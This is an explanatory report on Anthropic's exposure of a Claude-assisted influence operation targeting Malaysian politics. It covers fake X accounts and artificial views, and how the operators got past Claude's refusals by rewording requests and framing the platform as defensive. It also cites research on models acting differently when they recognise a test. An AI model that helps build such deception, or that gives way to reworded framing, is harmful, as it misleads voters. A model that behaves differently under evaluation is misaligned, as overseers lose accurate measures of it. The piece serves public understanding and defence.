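The accounts commented on posts and shared the operators' content. Anthropic published screenshots of some of the profiles. A Malaysian reading the replies under a news story might have taken the accounts for other Malaysians. The accounts also added likes and views to posts the operators chose. Inflating a view count takes much less skill than posing as a citizen, because other users can't see who viewed a post.

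Anthropic has not published any of the comments or said which languages the accounts used. Knowing the languages would help show whom the operators hoped to influence, because posts in Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil would each reach a different part of the electorate.

The platform's software warmed up each account with a period of ordinary-looking activity before the operators used it. An account that praises one politician from its first day looks suspicious to X and to anyone who opens the profile. The software also regularly changed some of the technical details that might reveal that a single operator was behind many accounts. These features show that the operators meant to deceive X as well as its users, but not that they succeeded. Anthropic could see how the software worked, but only X knows how many accounts it caught.

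Warming up an account does not hide its creation date. In the separate case of the 70 fake news sites, Anthropic found more than 250 commenting accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, when the sites appeared. Anthropic gives no creation dates for the accounts in the Malaysian case. X profiles show the month each account joined, so anyone could look for a similar cluster among the accounts Anthropic listed, unless X has removed them.

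### The dashboard and the million views

The dashboards that counted likes and views also let an operator set the total number of artificial views for each target. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on Prime Minister Anwar's account, made "in support of" him, but does not report that the views arrived. The request alone doesn't show whether Anwar or anyone around him knew about it. Anthropic also describes a dashboard that recorded figures in the millions for the account of a senior government official, whom it does not name. That official may or may not be Anwar, so the figures don't prove that the operators fulfilled the request.

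A million views from a thousand accounts is a thousand views each. If Anwar posted five times a day and every account viewed every post once, a million views would take 200 days. It could take much less time if the accounts viewed each post repeatedly.

A million extra views is also less impressive than it sounds, and might not look odd to anyone when spread over many posts by a head of government. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) studied *Community Notes*, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts on X, and found that posts with a note rated helpful averaged 2.73 million views each. Those posts had spread unusually widely, so they are a poor guide to how many views a normal post gets.

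The operators' figures are weak evidence that the fake accounts even produced the views. The dashboard may have counted views the software attempted, including any that X rejected. Or it may have copied the public totals under the official's posts, in which case many of the views came from real people. The figures could also have been test data or numbers meant to impress a buyer.

X could compare the dashboard with its own records. The official could have checked too, but according to X's developer documentation, an account's owner can retrieve private metrics only for posts from the previous 30 days. When Anthropic published its report on 10 September, the official could no longer retrieve them for posts made before about 11 August.

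### What does X count as a view?

According to X's *About view counts*, a post gets a view when any logged-in user sees it, anywhere on X and whether or not they follow the author. The same person can count more than once, for example by opening a post on a computer and then on a phone. Authors' views of their own posts also count. X's developer documentation describes impressions, a related measure, as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen.

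A view count therefore measures how often posts appeared on screens, and an artificial view need not involve a reader. Even a million genuine views might come from 200,000 people who each scrolled past five times, some of whom may not have read a word.

So even if the operators delivered every view in the request, none of those views was a voter seeing a post. They could matter only by changing what real users saw in their feeds or what those users thought when they noticed the view count.

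### Could inflated numbers attract real readers?

X's default feed, called "For You", mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. In a description of the system from May 2026, X (2026) explains that a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. X gives each action a weight and adds up the results:

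score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

If a like had a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10 (invented figures), a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Predicted blocks and reports lower a post's score. Its existing view count is not one of the 15 predictions.

Artificial views might still have an indirect effect, because X's system also collects engagement counts for the posts it is considering. It is clearer how fake likes and reposts could help a post spread. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg says in the institute's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that the model learned to treat likes, replies and reposts as signs that a post may interest others. A repost can also put a post in front of the reposter's followers, although this achieves little if the followers are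 fake too.

Outsiders have struggled to calculate how large such effects would be. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X released in 2025 and found 13 places where it depended on a model, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. They also describe an analysis of X's 2023 release that found a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If a similar ratio still holds, sellers who deliver views are providing one of the least useful kinds of engagement.

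Two recent experiments found little sign of the other possibility, that people trust or share a post because it looks popular. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants saw news headlines with no engagement figures or with low, medium or high ones. Across about 21,000 ratings, the figures had no significant effect on how accurate people thought a headline was or how willing they were to share it.

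Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, moving the same posts to different positions and hiding the vote and comment counts from some participants. The counts made no significant difference to which posts people chose or how trustworthy they found them. But moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40%. Fake engagement would therefore be most useful if it pushed a post up the feed, which raw views are poorly suited to do.

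Neither experiment tested a politician's account, and all the Reddit posts were already popular. A leader whose posts get almost no attention may look weak, an effect these studies could not have measured. Journalists and party colleagues might also treat view counts as a rough opinion poll, and the counts may have mattered most to whoever was paying for them.

### Why did Anthropic choose Category Two?

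In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed a way to compare influence operations while they are still running. He calls the place where an operation first plants its material the insertion point. A breakout happens when people outside the operation carry the message from there into a new community. The scale's six categories record how far the message has spread in this way.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | An example from Nimmo |
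|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign on Twitter in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | It breaks out on a single platform, or appears on several without breaking out | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese spam network |
| Three | It breaks out on several platforms | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories in their early stages |
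| Four | Mainstream media report its content | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat its message | Donald Trump's 2016 claim about Google, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which senior officials resigned |

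Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it had assets on several platforms and there was no evidence of a breakout. The same was true of Spamouflage Dragon, a network that ran hundreds of accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only other members of the network reacted to its posts.

The rating is reasonable, but neither half of it is very secure. Beyond X, Anthropic names only Malaysia Pulse and a YouTube channel with one video. An assessor who thought these too minor to count would choose Category One. Anthropic also found no breakout, but a search of X's own data would be stronger evidence. In a separate case, the company matched text from Claude to a post on a Russian state outlet's Telegram channel, which had about 2,000 views. It reports no comparable match for the Malaysian accounts and no count of their genuine reposts.

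Anthropic says it found no evidence of a breakout, and it doesn't describe even a small audience for the operation. Koh reports that Anthropic found no signs of "significant traction", which could suggest that the operation gained some.

Anthropic's ratings are also hard to compare. It gave the Bangladeshi fake-news operation a Category Three rating after finding matching videos on several social networks, although it had no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires breakouts on several platforms, so the Bangladeshi case looks like another Category Two. Its higher rating therefore doesn't show that it reached more people than the Malaysian operation.

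A rating describes an operation at a particular moment, and Nimmo notes that even hostile coverage can spread an operation's message. The newspaper stories of September 2026 probably did not lift the Malaysian case to Category Four, because they reported Anthropic's findings about the operation and did not pass on its content. Anthropic had withheld the dossiers' allegations, so reporters who relied on its account could not repeat them. The questions in Parliament don't make it a Category Six either, because MPs were responding to the exposure of the operation and not to its content.

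### What does the scale leave out?

The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Nimmo uses spread because a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. He argues that researchers can't practically measure persuasion while an operation is running, since they rarely know its goal and many other things affect opinion at the same time.

He also warns against using large totals as a substitute. He cites press reports that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, may have reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook between 2015 and 2017. That figure showed that the operation was big, but not how often each person saw a post or how much of the apparent engagement came from fake accounts. A dashboard total in the millions, compiled by the people running the fake accounts, is much weaker evidence than Facebook's estimate of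 126 million.

The scale tracks the spread of a message from one community to another, so it is poorly suited to artificial views, which inflate the count under a politician's post without spreading a message of the operators' own. The operators could have delivered all million views without moving the operation up a category. A dossier handed privately to one influential person might also do serious damage without changing the rating.

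*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also argues that the scale works better for operations that seek virality than for those that don't need wide exposure. It cites Anthropic's own April 2025 comment that investigators need additional ways to assess operations that build relationships and work their way into communities. It proposes a framework that accounts for community integration and individual conversations between people and AI. This would help more in assessing fake accounts that slowly befriend people than in assessing a service that sells volume.

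### Have X, YouTube or outside researchers acted?

Neither X nor YouTube appears to have said publicly whether it removed the accounts or the channel. They may have acted without announcing it. Anthropic's ban on the operators using Claude did not close their X accounts, and software they had already built could keep running without Claude.

In the Malaysian case, Anthropic published indicators, including fake accounts, and says it used them to map the operation and disrupt future misuse. It does not say whether it also contacted X directly, though it says it shared indicators with industry and research partners in the Russian and Iranian cases covered in the same report.

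No independent analysis of the accounts appears to have been published either. A researcher could start with Anthropic's list and record which accounts still exist, when they joined and whose posts they shared. The most useful evidence of reach would be replies and reposts from users unconnected to the network. If every reaction came from accounts on the list or others like them, that would support Anthropic's rating.

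The mix of reactions would be a less reliable clue that software was involved, because low-credibility material attracts many reposts and few replies anyway. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) compared posts on X with the same total engagement and found that replies made up 33.0% of engagement for low-credibility posts and 46.4% for high-credibility ones.

Malaysians had other reasons to suspect fake support online. Morden mentions earlier reports of coordinated efforts to artificially amplify political support, and Sheik Mazrul covered the allegations about Anwar that came up in Parliament in October. No public evidence connects either to the accounts Anthropic found, so they don't confirm Anthropic's findings.

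### Does AI persuasion work outside the laboratory?

AI can change people's opinions when they give it their attention, as the experiments on tailored messages showed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that frontier AI was more persuasive in conversation than human experts who had prepared and had incentives to win people over.

But the researchers in these studies supply the audience, while a propagandist has to find one, which may be harder than persuading it. The same paper notes that content varies far more in how much exposure it gets than in how persuasive it is per view. A post that is half as persuasive as another but reaches 100 times as many people has 50 times the total effect.

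The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested whether covert persuasion by a chatbot changes political views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

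The researchers found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions differ. The 95% confidence interval ran from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one policy question, the hidden persuasion produced a shift of one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

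This is partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end.

But lack of exposure can't explain the whole gap. If the hidden persuasion had no effect on the 40% who never encountered it, the average effect on the others was about 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations. This rough estimate is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about something else seems much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

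The chatbot had persuaded people in an earlier test on the same participants. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with it and told it to present a favourable view. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

### What does this imply for the Malaysian accounts?

The experiment tested a chatbot, and a network of fake accounts could be more persuasive in some ways and less in others. Fake accounts can raise a subject themselves, and many of them can repeat a claim until it looks like common opinion. The experiment didn't measure the effect of either. But its participants had chosen to talk to the chatbot and had used it for a month, whereas a fake account is usually a stranger whose post may be on the screen for a second or two.

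The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, which should make them easier to persuade. Many Malaysians, by contrast, have held their views on race, religion and the monarchy for most of their lives. A stranger's post probably shifted those views no more than a familiar assistant shifted opinions on basic income.

The operation therefore most likely had close to zero effect on Malaysian opinion overall. This estimate rests mainly on the lack of any known audience, and much less on the quality of Claude's writing. A better model would have made the posts more convincing without getting them readers. The estimate would need to change if X's records showed that many real users had seen or shared the posts.

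An average can also miss harm that involves only a few people. Nimmo describes how the Internet Research Agency organised two rallies in Houston on the same day in May 2016, one against an Islamic centre and one in its defence. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first and about 60 to the second, and nobody was hurt. No opinion survey would have detected so small a response, but the Facebook invitation had encouraged people to bring guns. There is no evidence that the Malaysian accounts set off anything similar, though a false post about religion or the rulers could be dangerous even if it angered only a small crowd.

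## What did Claude do, what did it refuse, and how was the account caught?

The operators used Claude to build the platform's software, including the constituency targeting system and the dashboards, and to write its news articles and successive drafts of the dossiers. Anthropic says they also used Claude to build and run the account network, but it doesn't explain what running the accounts involved. Claude may have written their comments or only maintained the code.

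### Why the building work matters

Anyone who writes well can produce a fake news article without AI, but far fewer people can write software that combines census tables with voter records, controls a thousand accounts and counts the results for each target. That normally takes a team of developers, which a client with a small budget might be unable to afford. The software also stays useful for as long as the operation lasts, while an article goes out of date within days.

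Other influence operations used Claude in the same way. Their operators had it produce databases of targets, systems for managing fake personas and scoring sheets for ranking their own staff, work that Anthropic says would otherwise need "a staffed program office". In a hacking case from the same report, one person built a platform that held tens of millions of rows of data and let users search by name for people linked to a political movement.

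It is harder to say how much labour Claude saved the Malaysian operation, because Anthropic doesn't report how many people used the account or how long the platform took to build. If the operators worked for a technology company, as Anthropic's findings suggest, they may already have had programmers and used Claude mainly to save time.

Much of the work also resembles what honest customers ask for.

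| What the operators used Claude for | Who else might ask for something similar |
|---|---|
| Combining census and electoral data by constituency | A party deciding where to canvass |
| Managing many social media accounts | A company with an account for each of its shops |
| Building dashboards that count likes and views | An advertising agency reporting to a client |
| Rewriting news articles | An editor shortening agency copy |
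| Revising a report on a politician | A journalist, or a researcher for a rival party |

A request to fix a chart of weekly views doesn't show whether the views came from real people. Programmers also routinely split large projects into small tasks, so the operators may not have been hiding anything when they asked for one piece at a time.

Few honest customers need some of these pieces, such as software that makes new accounts look established or a setting for the number of artificial views. But the operators presented the platform as a defensive tool against disinformation, and someone testing defences might have a reason to imitate fake accounts. Anthropic doesn't say whether they also described it that way to Claude.

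The operators built all this without Anthropic's strongest models. Among the Claude families, Haiku is the smallest and cheapest, Sonnet is in the middle and Opus is larger. Fable and Mythos form a more capable class above them. In all the cases in its report, Anthropic found misuse of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one distillation case that involved the stronger class. It has not said which of the three families or which versions the operators used, so nobody outside the company can match the case to a particular model's test scores.

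### What Claude refused

According to Anthropic, Claude refused or only partly fulfilled the operators' requests "at several points". Once, it identified a dossier as material for political defamation. Another time, it objected to wording that explicitly referred to a psychological operation, a military term for a planned effort to influence what people think and feel. The operators negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

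Anthropic doesn't say how many requests the operators made, so it's unclear whether five refusals were a large or small share. It also doesn't say what the operators obtained after each refusal, and they may never have finished some of what they were building. But the refusals did not stop the project, because the platform ended up managing more than a thousand accounts alongside a working news site.

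Both published examples of refusals concern hostile text. The account software and the artificial views were at least as deceptive as the dossiers, and some of the other refusals may have covered them. If none did, Claude was better at recognising hostile language than at recognising a system designed to deceive, which would be a serious weakness because so much of the work was code.

Something similar happened in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help run a pro-Russian radio operation. The operator wanted to score staff partly on their politics. According to Anthropic, when Claude flagged this, the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have made them targets for the security forces. That refusal seems to have prevented the worst version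 of the request, though the operator then tried a different approach.

These cases show the limits of judging requests one at a time, because a user can reword a request without changing its purpose. A reviewer who saw the whole account could weigh a mildly worded request alongside the earlier refusal, the dossiers and the fake accounts, and would probably reach a different conclusion from one who saw only the latest message.

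But an earlier refusal doesn't prove bad intent. Suppose a campaign researcher asks for an "attack dossier" on a rival, Claude refuses, and the researcher then asks for a sourced summary of the rival's voting record. Claude should help, because the researcher is now asking for different work. By Anthropic's account, the operators in the Malaysian case only reworded their requests and still had the same aim. A single request often doesn't contain enough information to tell these situations apart.

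### How Anthropic found the account

Anthropic says its internal detections led it to the Malaysian account. The Central African case started instead with a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence, and Anthropic found the network of 70 fake news sites through investigations it was already conducting.

According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company uses automated classifiers to look for signs of policy violations and a threat intelligence team to investigate coordinated abuse. Anthropic hasn't said which signals exposed the operators, but the refused requests may have been among them. If so, the refusals helped end the operators' access even though they hadn't stopped the work.

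Classifiers alone would not be enough, because violations are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% involved requests that broke its election integrity policies. At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 20 violations. A classifier that caught all 20 but wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of the innocent conversations would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct. Repeated flags on the same account, for different parts of what looks like one project, would be much better evidence than any single flag.

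A model developer has its best view of an operation before any posts appear, but the Malaysian case is a weak example of this. The operators had registered the news site's domain, posted a video and assembled their accounts by the time Anthropic published its findings, and probably by the time it imposed the ban. Anthropic says it disrupted the 70-site network early, before the network could build an authentic audience, but makes no such claim about the Malaysian operation.

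Anthropic used the indicators it recovered, including code repositories, domains and accounts, to look for the rest of the operation. Such traces can connect assets that look unrelated. For example, all the sites in the 70-site network ran from a single deployment (one shared technical setup), and an identifier for that deployment tied them to one account. Anthropic says it mapped the Malaysian operation's "full footprint" this way. That may be too strong, because Anthropic could have missed accounts that the operators never mentioned to Claude and that shared no server or domain with the rest.

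### Anthropic's election rules and tests

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using Claude for deceptive political campaigns or for fake digital content meant to influence political discourse. It also prohibits voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about how to vote. The Malaysian platform plainly broke the rules on deceptive campaigns and fake content.

Anthropic has tested its models against election misuse since at least 2024. *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* describes how experts start with questions an ordinary user might ask, then move to more adversarial ones, trying each prompt several times. On 24 April 2026, a few weeks before someone registered Malaysia Pulse's domain, Anthropic published tests of two models that were then current.

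| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate | 100% appropriate | 99.8% appropriate |
| Simulated influence operations over several turns of conversation | 94% appropriate | 90% appropriate |

In the first test, an appropriate response meant declining a harmful request, such as one for election misinformation, or helping with a legitimate one, such as one for campaign material. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Sonnet's 99.8% amounts to about one wrong response in 600.

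The simulated influence operations are closer to the Malaysian case because each conversation follows a bad actor's tactics step by step. Both models did worse on these tests than on the 600 prompts. Opus 4.7's 6% failure rate also becomes more serious when someone keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%, chance of producing at least one inappropriate response. For Sonnet 4.6, the chance would be about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, and one inappropriate response is far from a working platform, but a persistent group can still have many chances to get harmful help from a model that scores well on single conversations.

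Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With their usual training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, an early model of the Mythos class, completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that even these two would need substantial human direction. The operators of the Malaysian campaign provided that direction, so a model could be useful to them without being able to run a campaign alone.

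### Have newer models done better?

Later results are mixed. Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on a new set of multi-turn election tests, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 5 in July 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's safety tests, shows that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, on election integrity, though within the margin of error. Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5 on influence operations in multi-turn conversations.

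The same document includes a test in Claude Code, the tool the Malaysian operation used for its dashboards. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared, both in Claude Code and in tasks where the model operates a computer. It also helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks. Anthropic ran this test without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so the result probably understates the protection customers get. The operators can't have used Opus 5.5, because Anthropic released its system card on 22 September, after exposing them.

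Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, shows how hard it has become to measure what a model could do for a propagandist. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people. It also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. This weakness matters when operators present their work as defence, although nobody misused a Mythos model in the Malaysian case.

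### What do high scores mean after this case?

The April scores are good evidence that Claude will refuse a plain request for election misinformation. They are much weaker evidence of how it will behave during a long software project in which most of the individual requests are ordinary. The Malaysian case is consistent with the scores, since Claude refused some of the operators' requests, but it shows that a model with a high refusal rate on test prompts can still be used to build a complete influence platform.

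One case also can't show how often the safeguards fail. A group that gave up early because Claude refused its requests would probably not appear in a report on the most notable misuse. A fairer measure would be the share of serious attempts that got as far as the Malaysian one, but Anthropic has not published that figure.

Anthropic's figures on how rarely people misuse Claude don't fill the gap. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) says that misuse "remained rare" during the American elections, and the earlier sample of 250,000 conversations suggests the same. But Anthropic's figures on political use cover people in the United States who use Claude.ai, its consumer app, so they might not include an operation aimed at Malaysia and built largely in Claude Code. Counting conversations also gives an operator who builds a thousand-account network no more weight than someone who asks for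 one misleading leaflet.

Test results in general also call for caution because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. These audits covered the model's general conduct, not elections, so they don't show that the April scores were too high. But if a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, real operators would meet fewer refusals than the scores imply.

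Anthropic could make its tests more informative by including whole projects, in which a simulated customer spends weeks asking for data tools, account software and articles, and the purpose becomes clear only gradually. It could then report how far each project got before Claude refused to continue or the monitoring caught it. That would test the model and the detection system together, as they work in practice.

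### Does a ban end an operation?

The operators could keep using the software they had already built. The ban probably did more harm to the news site, because its rewriting system needed a model for each new article. To restart the site, the operators would have had to find another model or pay someone to write.

The Malaysian operators might also have returned to Claude. Across its influence cases, Anthropic found people disguising their location, rotating accounts and reaching Claude through intermediaries, but it doesn't say that these operators did so. For some other cases it reports removing both the account and the organisation behind it, but for Malaysia it mentions only an account.

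Other companies' models are an obvious alternative for the operators. Modern language models can easily rewrite a news story, and the operators had already done much of the harder programming. But other developers may refuse them too. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* compares the three companies' election plans and finds those of OpenAI and Anthropic notably similar. It adds that no other major platform had yet made a public statement about generative AI and the election. A company can enforce rules without publishing an election plan, so this doesn't show that the others would have let the operators use their models.

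Models that anyone can download are harder to control because the developer cannot ban accounts or monitor conversations when a group runs the model on its own computers. The operators would lose some convenience and perhaps some quality by switching to one, but Malaysia Pulse did not need top-quality writing.

A ban can still be worthwhile if it slows the operators down and helps others know what to look for. Another AI company that finds the same code repository or domain in a customer's project now has a reason to investigate. Public exposure may hurt the operators more than losing the account, since a firm that sells covert influence depends on secrecy.

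No public evidence shows whether the operators resumed work. Anthropic almost certainly banned the account by the end of August 2026, so if web archives of Malaysia Pulse contain newly rewritten articles from September or later, the operators found a replacement for Claude. If the articles stop abruptly in the summer, the date of the last one might help show when Anthropic closed the account.

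## Who ran the operation, and who paid for it?

The operation may have involved three separate parties: the people using the account Anthropic banned, the company that sold the platform, and the client. Anthropic has named only the alleged seller, BBS.

### The people who used the account

Anthropic writes of "the actor" in some places and "the actors" in others, so it's unclear whether one person or a team used Claude. It also doesn't say where they were. The operation's only connection to Turkey is BBS, so the users could have been in Istanbul, Kuala Lumpur or somewhere else. Anthropic is more specific in other cases, placing the person behind the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in a particular district and identifying one user in the Russian state-media case as a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova.

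The people using Claude had it write the platform's software. A customer who had bought access to a finished product would have had little reason to do that, so these users were probably closer to the seller than to a buyer. But several people can share an account, and whoever revised the dossiers may not have written the code.

Anthropic probably knows more than it has published. In one of its Iranian cases, it linked an operation to an official partly through telemetry, the technical records of how someone uses an account. It doesn't say what telemetry showed for the Malaysian account.

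### How strong is the link to BBS?

Anthropic says it found "clear links" between the platform and BBS, and adds without qualification that the company sold access to the platform. The second claim goes further than the first. A server that BBS rented, a company email address attached to a code repository, or BBS's name on a brochure would each link the company to the platform. Showing that BBS sold access would take something like an invoice, or an offer from someone authorized to act for the company.

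Anthropic doesn't say which of its published indicators, if any, belonged to BBS. It quotes sales documentation describing the platform as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". It attributes the documentation to "the threat actor" and doesn't say whose name was on it. Koh writes that BBS marketed the platform in those words. That is a reasonable reading of Anthropic's account, but it assumes that BBS is the threat actor, which BBS denies.

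A company's name on a sales document is weak evidence because anyone can put it there. Control of the company's servers or private code would be stronger evidence because it is harder to fake, although a former employee who kept a password might have it. Payments into BBS's bank account would be stronger still.

Anthropic was more open about its evidence in the Iranian cases. It says the users repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude, some of their documents carried official branding, and public sources corroborated who the individuals were. Readers can judge that kind of evidence without seeing the conversations, but the phrase "clear links" doesn't describe any evidence for them to judge.

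Anthropic also gives no confidence level for the link to BBS. In the Russian state-media case, it says with "high confidence" that the users passed Claude's output to Russian state outlets. It gives no rating in the Iranian cases either, so the lack of one here is not by itself a sign of doubt. But Anthropic calls the links "clear" without saying how sure it is about what they mean.

Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold the details, which could expose private individuals or show other operators how it caught this one. Its finding still deserves weight, because its investigators could see the account's requests and a company takes a legal risk by publicly naming another firm if it is wrong. Some connection between BBS and the platform seems likely. It is much less certain that BBS's management knew about the platform or sold it, since the only public evidence is Anthropic's statement.

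### What BBS has said

BBS replied on 11 September, the day after Anthropic published, in a Turkish statement on its LinkedIn page. According to Malaysiakini, the company denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" and said that an internal review was under way. The review would consider whether someone, possibly people previously associated with the company, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. BBS said it would file a criminal complaint against those responsible with the chief public prosecutor's office once it had initial concrete findings.

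This denial is consistent with much of what Anthropic reports. If a former associate had built the platform on BBS's servers, Anthropic would have found real links to the company, and BBS could truthfully say it had not approved the work. The two accounts conflict over whether BBS sold access.

BBS promised to file a complaint against whoever misused its name or assets. In the passages Malaysiakini quotes, BBS does not threaten to sue Anthropic or demand a correction, though it refers more broadly to "necessary legal actions". Anthropic's report still named BBS in December 2026.

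There is no public sign that BBS has filed the complaint or finished its review. It could have filed the complaint without announcing it, and it hasn't clearly broken its promise, because the complaint was conditional on findings. Nearly three months after the statement, its suggestion that someone else was responsible is still only a possibility. BBS has not said publicly which assets that person might have used or what role they had held.

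A complaint could matter more than another denial because prosecutors may be able to obtain company records, payment details and testimony that neither journalists nor Anthropic can demand. They could also find evidence against BBS, so filing a complaint would be a considerable risk for a company that knew it was responsible.

### Did BBS say that Anthropic had the wrong company?

DonanımHaber reports a different defence, in which the accused company rejects the allegation and attributes it to a similarity of names. That would mean Anthropic had confused two businesses. The LinkedIn statement instead raises the possibility that someone misused the name or assets of the company Anthropic meant.

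The two defences are hard to reconcile, because a firm that merely shared a name with the culprit would have little reason to investigate its own former associates. But a company caught by surprise might raise both possibilities on the first day, before it knew what had happened.

A second firm may also have replied. The headline of *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026), from the Turkish news site 12punto, says "BBS Teknoloji" rejected the allegations, while the article gives the name of the company in Anthropic's report as BBS Bilişim Teknolojileri. The shorter name could be an abbreviation. It could also belong to another business that wanted to clarify that Anthropic didn't mean it, in which case DonanımHaber could have credited that firm's explanation to the wrong company. A simpler possibility is that a journalist misreported BBS's concern about misuse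 of its name as a claim about similar names.

No published source establishes which of these happened. Malaysiakini found BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri in Turkey's trade registry gazette, so the name in Anthropic's report belongs to a real company. The company replied as the one Anthropic had accused, and the passages Malaysiakini quotes from its statement don't mention a similar name, so the mistaken-identity defence can't safely be attributed to BBS.

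### What the requests suggest about a client

The request for a million artificial views on Anwar's account is the most direct clue to a beneficiary. Anthropic says it was "in support of" the prime minister, but has not published the request or said who made it. A party colleague or a wealthy admirer could have made it without telling Anwar, to make him look more popular. The operators could also have chosen the account themselves, as an obvious one for a test.

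The person behind the request may even have wanted to embarrass Anwar by later exposing the fake views. Anthropic's description makes this unlikely, since its investigators presumably read the request in context, but people sometimes order artificial engagement for posts that aren't their own.

The dossiers targeted an opposition politician and civil-society organisations, which also seems to suggest that someone sympathetic to the government was behind the operation. But opposition politicians have rivals in their own and other opposition parties, and the cooperation between Barisan Nasional and PAS in state elections makes the two sides harder to tell apart. Without the politician's name, it's impossible to say who had most to gain. The choice of civil-society organisations might reveal more, because a group that campaigns on one issue has a narrower set of enemies.

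The operators also needed some knowledge of Malaysian politics to choose these targets. They could have got it from a Malaysian client or partner, but they could also have got it from a newspaper or from Claude.

The focus on race, religion and royalty is harder to explain if the client wanted to help Anwar. His alliance relies heavily on Chinese and Indian voters and is weak among Malays, so posts that inflamed Malay grievances would probably help its opponents. But a pro-government client could still have used the profiles to find constituencies where the alliance was losing Malay support. Anthropic doesn't report what messages the operators intended for any constituency.

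Taken together, the requests Anthropic published look more favourable to the government than to the opposition, but they are only a selection. If the operators had several clients, or were preparing samples for several, the unpublished requests might have favoured the opposition.

Neither Anwar nor his office appears to have publicly addressed who asked for the views. His side came closest to replying in an October exchange in Parliament that Sheik Mazrul covered, when PKR's Amirudin sidestepped the subject of fake social media support. It isn't clear whether the allegations raised there were the ones in Anthropic's report. Silence is weak evidence either way, because a politician who knew nothing about the request would have little to say.

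Some Malaysians called on the government to identify who had financed and directed the operation, Abd. Halim (2026) reported on 16 September in *Siasat segera siapa biayai operasi politik AI*. These could be different people, for instance if a businessman paid and a campaign strategist gave the instructions. The authorities had no answer by late November, when the communications regulator was still waiting for Anthropic in its inquiry, according to Morden.

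### The approach to the MCMC

Anthropic says the operators "pursued a contract" with the MCMC but that it found no evidence they succeeded. This doesn't rule out a contract, because a signed one might never have passed through the Claude account.

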